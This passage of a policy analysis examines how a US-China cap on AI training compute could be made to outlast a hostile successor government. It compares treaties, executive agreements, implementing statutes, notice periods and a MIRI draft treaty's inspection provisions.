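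These judgements can only be rough. The cases are all famous, and agreements usually become famous because somebody fought over them. Thousands of American agreements on extradition, aviation or scientific research pass from one president to the next with little public attention, so the list above makes inherited agreements look more fragile than they are. The cases are also not independent. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and, twice, the Paris Agreement, and his dislike of such commitments could explain all four exits. Six American precedents are too few to separate the effects of four possible causes that often occur together.

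The AI accords add even less evidence than their number suggests. They have been through one change of American president, and they required little that the new president did not already want to do. A compute cap that forced American companies to stop building larger models would put far more pressure on a successor, and no government has yet inherited one.

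## How to make an AI agreement outlast the government that signs it

A determined later government can leave any agreement, but negotiators can slow its exit and give that government more to lose by leaving. They can also get legislatures to pass national laws that stay in force after the state leaves. Most of these protections make the agreement harder to reach, because a government that expects to be held to its promises for longer will promise less.

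### Legal form and early work with legislators

Nyarko found that Senate-approved treaties last longer than executive agreements. But if both require six months' notice, a president can leave either about as easily, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal. The treaty's main advantage is political, since some senators from the next president's party will usually have voted for it.

Legislators are more likely to defend an agreement they helped to shape. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group, whose members travelled to Geneva during the US-Soviet talks. Three years later the Senate approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously, although Reagan's support probably mattered more than the group did.

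Some members of Congress want a similar role in AI talks with China. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes a proposal by Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley that would direct the State Department to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards and update Congress every month. The 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September 2026 also said they wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems, among other subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces part of their letter.

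Early involvement has drawbacks. Monthly updates would give opponents regular chances to attack unfinished terms, and leaks would show Chinese negotiators which American demands were negotiable. A briefing also won't win over a senator who objects to the whole relationship. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports that the Republican Steve Daines praised the September summit as stabilising, while the Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". Confidential briefings for committee leaders of both parties would probably bring most of the benefit with less risk.

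### Advance authorisation, as in nuclear trade

Congress can also set the terms of an agreement before negotiations begin. The best American model is section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs exports of reactors and nuclear fuel. The U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* forbids nuclear cooperation with another country until the president has received a proposed agreement stating its terms, duration and scope. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that an agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must normally meet. For instance, the partner must accept permanent safeguards on whatever it receives and must not pass it on without American consent.

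The president consults two committees for at least 30 days and then puts the agreement before Congress for another 60, counting only days when Congress is in continuous session. An agreement that meets all the conditions can then enter into force unless a joint resolution against it becomes law. An agreement that the president has exempted from a condition needs Congress's approval. Since 2008 the president has also had to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of negotiations.

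This procedure lowers the number of Senate votes a president needs. The president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If every senator votes, the agreement survives with the support of 34, while a treaty needs 67. The United States has concluded more than 20 agreements with individual countries under section 123.

A similar law for compute could require equal caps for both countries, inspections, and a right to suspend the cap if the other country exceeded it. It would also need penalties and rules on warrants, because a compute cap would restrict what companies do at home, while the nuclear law, Section 123, mostly concerns exports that the government already licenses.

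The main difficulty is passing the law, which would usually take 60 senators. Those senators might insist on conditions that China would never accept. An agreement that survives only because of a veto also has little support to protect it later.

Another risk is that a legislature can approve an agreement but attach conditions that delay its use, as happened with China's own nuclear agreement with the United States. The U.S. Congress (1985) approved it by a joint resolution that became law on 16 December 1985, less than five months after the two governments signed it. But the resolution made exports depend on presidential certifications about China's conduct, and no president gave them until Bill Clinton did in January 1998, so the agreement was in force for twelve years before American companies could use it.

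### Implementing legislation

A statute that implements an agreement can stay in force after the country leaves it. As American precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol. If a president withdrew from the protocol, the Clean Air Act would still restrict ozone-depleting chemicals.

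The most durable law may be one that Congress passes for domestic reasons, because support for it will not depend on relations with Beijing. Two bills before the House in late 2026 could make a cap on training compute easier to enforce, though neither would impose one. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the second bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

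Congress moves slowly on AI, however. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that two representatives released in June 2026. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER and kill switch bills were still pending in late November and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

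Legislators would also have to decide who sets the cap. If the statute fixes it, only Congress can change it, and the figure will soon be out of date. If an agency sets it, a president hostile to the agreement can have the agency raise it. One compromise would let the agency lower the cap alone but require a vote in Congress to raise it.

### Notice periods and fixed terms

A long notice period for withdrawal gives the other parties time to react and might keep the agreement in force until after an election. But it protects the agreement's substance only if the withdrawing government keeps complying during that period. Trump, for example, abandoned the American climate target before the US withdrawal took effect.

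It is easier to get a doubtful legislature to accept a fixed term, because it knows when the commitment ends. A new government that renews the agreement may also be readier to comply, because it has chosen the commitment itself. But a fixed-term agreement expires if nobody renews it. Biden extended New START only two days before it would have expired, and if he had taken office three weeks later, the treaty would already have expired.

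Finke raises two further problems with expiry dates. AI developers who expected a cap to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and opponents of the cap could focus their lobbying on the expiry date. Automatic renewal would help with both. A five-year cap would continue for another five years unless one party objected a year before the end. A hostile government could still object, but it would have to do so openly and give the other side a year's warning.

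### A standing body, and benefits that stop on exit

A permanent organisation can adjust technical rules without a new round of ratification, and its inspectors keep working through elections. However, a government that dislikes the organisation can cripple it while remaining a member. Trump's administration blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. Biden's administration continued the block.

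Negotiators can also discourage withdrawal by giving members benefits they would lose by leaving. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals it controls between members and non-members. Under section 123, the United States must have the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the recipient sets off a nuclear device or ends its international safeguards agreement. A compute accord could similarly let countries that import AI chips receive new supplies and software updates only while they remain members.

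Finding a benefit that would keep the United States in an agreement is harder, because it designs most of the chips. China could promise steady supplies of rare earths, but a president who distrusted the agreement would see that as another reason to end American dependence on China. Linking AI to trade also exposes the agreement to disputes over other issues, as Britain found when the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. The main benefit that either leading power would lose by leaving is the other's restraint, which will matter little to a president who is confident of winning an AI race.

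### The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues

The most complete attempt to combine these devices is a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft is a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. A secret cluster of 16 such chips would take about two years to reach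 the ban's threshold. The draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms and chips, which could otherwise undermine the limits.

The treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. A state that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and the budget by consensus. A technical body under the council would run inspections and propose rule changes. Its director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty. Other members could recommend amendments but could not vote on them, which would be a problem for any country whose constitution requires parliament to approve new obligations.

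Under the draft, inspectors from both leading countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing, on site. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Each party would have to pass laws punishing banned research. Any party could ask for a surprise inspection, and the inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, the surrender of hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, parties would be allowed to sabotage or attack facilities used to build superintelligence.

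The consensus rule protects the limits well, because a new American president who wanted a higher threshold could not get one without China's consent. But the same rule weakens enforcement against the two countries that matter most, since either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own verification effort, using intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Even so, a president who opposed the treaty might see no need to withdraw, because blocking the budget and refusing inspections would do much of the same damage without a notice period or the loss of chips.

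Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they left out, such as "killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. These would make leaving the agreement nearly pointless for a government that wanted to race ahead. The Senate seems very unlikely to approve one. A false alarm or a hacked switch could also destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

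### A compute cap signed in June 2027

Suppose the United States and China sign a cap on training compute on 1 June 2027. A president who campaigned against it takes office on 20 January 2029 and gives written notice of withdrawal the same day. The cap lets a party withdraw without giving a reason, Congress has not restricted withdrawal, and any votes the agreement needed took place before the inauguration. The House figure in the table assumes all 435 members vote.

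| Form of the cap | Votes needed in Congress | Earliest lawful exit | American rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | None | 20 January 2029 | None |
| Sole executive agreement, six months' notice | None | 20 July 2029 | None, except orders to federal agencies, which the new president can cancel |
| Congressional-executive agreement with an implementing statute | 218 in the House, and 60 in the Senate to end debate | 20 July 2029 with six months' notice, 20 January 2030 with twelve | The statute, until Congress repeals it |
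| Senate-approved treaty, twelve months' notice | 67 in the Senate, if all attend | 20 January 2030 | None, unless Congress also passed a statute |

A political commitment takes almost no time to make and has the best chance of agreement, because neither government takes a legal risk. It could begin on the day of signature and might produce almost twenty months of restraint before the inauguration. But China would know that the president who signed it could not use it to compel American companies.

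A **sole executive agreement** is just as quick and adds six months of legal obligation under the next president. But it suits a compute cap poorly because it would bind the United States and not American companies. Members of Congress who felt bypassed could refuse to fund inspections, and the new president could use the lack of a Senate vote as an excuse to stop complying immediately, though that argument is weak.

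A **congressional-executive agreement** would need a bill to pass before the Congress that sits in June 2027 ends on 3 January 2029, seventeen days before the opponent takes office. A bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a cap negotiated by a Republican president would need votes from both parties there. The pace of the 2026 bills suggests that nineteen months is enough only if congressional leaders make the cap a priority.

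Passing the bill would give the agreement its best protection at home. The new president could withdraw the United States from the agreement by July 2029, but repealing the statute would normally take 60 senators, so 41 could block it. The new administration could decline to enforce the statute, but companies would still have to consider the administration after it, because the federal government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. A president who took office in January 2033 could sue a laboratory that broke the cap in March 2029, unless the laboratory had already settled the case.

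Once the United States had left the agreement, the statute would still hold American companies to the cap while Chinese companies were free of it, and Congress would come under heavy pressure to repeal the statute. Legislators might foresee this in 2027 and insist that the statute expire with the agreement. This would win votes but let the president end the domestic rules by leaving the agreement. A better compromise would let the statute lapse only if Congress passed a short resolution after the exit, under rules that guaranteed a quick vote by simple majority.

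**A Senate-approved treaty** has the longest notice period and the lowest chance of approval. How long approval would take is very uncertain. The Senate approved the INF Treaty less than six months after Reagan signed it, New START about eight and a half months after signing, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after signing. At New START's pace, the Senate would approve the cap in mid-February 2028; at the convention's pace, in September 2031. If the Senate had not voted by January 2029, the new president could write to China that the United States did not intend to join, and the United States would then have no further obligations.

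Even a treaty that entered into force fairly quickly could bind the United States for less time than an executive agreement. If the executive agreement took effect on signature, it would run for more than 25 months, until 20 July 2029. A treaty that entered into force in mid-February 2028 would run for about 23 months, until 20 January 2030. Negotiators could close this gap by having the treaty apply provisionally while the Senate considered it, but only for things the president could already do alone. The treaty would still need a separate statute to bind companies.

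For a cap on private companies, the statute matters more than the choice between six and twelve months' notice. Negotiators who expect about 60 votes in the Senate should choose the congressional-executive route. If they expect fewer, they would do better to start with something smaller than a cap.

### The case for looser terms

One objection is that AI changes too fast for durable rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the 2027 limit would by January 2029 achieve what had taken about six times as much computing when the two countries signed, and by January 2030 what had taken about eighteen times as much. A fixed cap would soon allow the capabilities it was meant to prevent.

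This is a good argument for adjustable numbers but a much weaker one for easy exit. A technical body can lower a threshold every year without changing the basic promise. Adjusting the numbers would not help against a new kind of AI that needed few chips, which Scher and colleagues accept would make enforcement much harder. The parties would then need a new agreement, which would be easier to negotiate if they were still meeting under the old one.

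Finke makes a better version of the objection. Governments are likely to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than in most areas of policy, so they will want a workable way to withdraw. A government that cannot withdraw may cheat instead. A treaty with a workable exit can therefore be more stable than a stricter one, particularly if the other parties cannot stop a violator's AI development. This counts against the draft's requirement that a departing state give up its chips, because a government might prefer to stay in and secretly break the rules to keep its chips.

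MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts from the US and China to meet regularly on how to test models for a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. Neither country would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the two countries should be negotiating limits, and say the governments should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

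Their plan would help an agreement last because a new government would inherit no concession it could regret. It would keep attending the meetings if they were useful, much as the British and American testing institutes kept working together after both countries changed government. The plan also reflects how little the United States and China have achieved so far. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade and politics.

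But parallel action works only for precautions that each country would take anyway. Each benefits from keeping its own models from helping terrorists, whatever the other does. With a compute cap, each may prefer that only its rival be capped, and neither will limit itself for long without some assurance that the other is doing the same. Technical exchanges can't provide that assurance, though they can prepare for it. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come later, once trust has grown. Scher and colleagues also begin with declarations and confidential disclosures and reach verified limits only in their third stage, so the two proposals differ more on the eventual goal than on what to do in 2027.

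The hardest objection to answer is that if voters elect a president who promised to end the cap, it seems wrong for the last government's signature to keep it in place. Part of the answer is that laws outlast elections too, and few people think a new president should be able to cancel them all on the first day. With a twelve-month notice period, a president who gives notice on taking office would be bound for a quarter of the term, which is a substantial delay, but voters would get what they chose for the rest of it. Approval by Congress also makes the commitment fairer, because the losing side will have had its say before the country was bound.

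That answer becomes weaker as leaving becomes harder. A clause that protects investors for twenty years, or makes a country surrender its chips, can leave voters with a right to withdraw that no sensible government would use. Supporters of a strict treaty would reply that a later government can lift a cap, but nobody may be able to undo the release of a dangerous superintelligence. Opponents would point out that delay also does irreversible harm, such as deaths from diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Treaty law can't settle that disagreement. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent has good reason to make leaving very hard, but that reason almost disappears if they think the risk is negligible.
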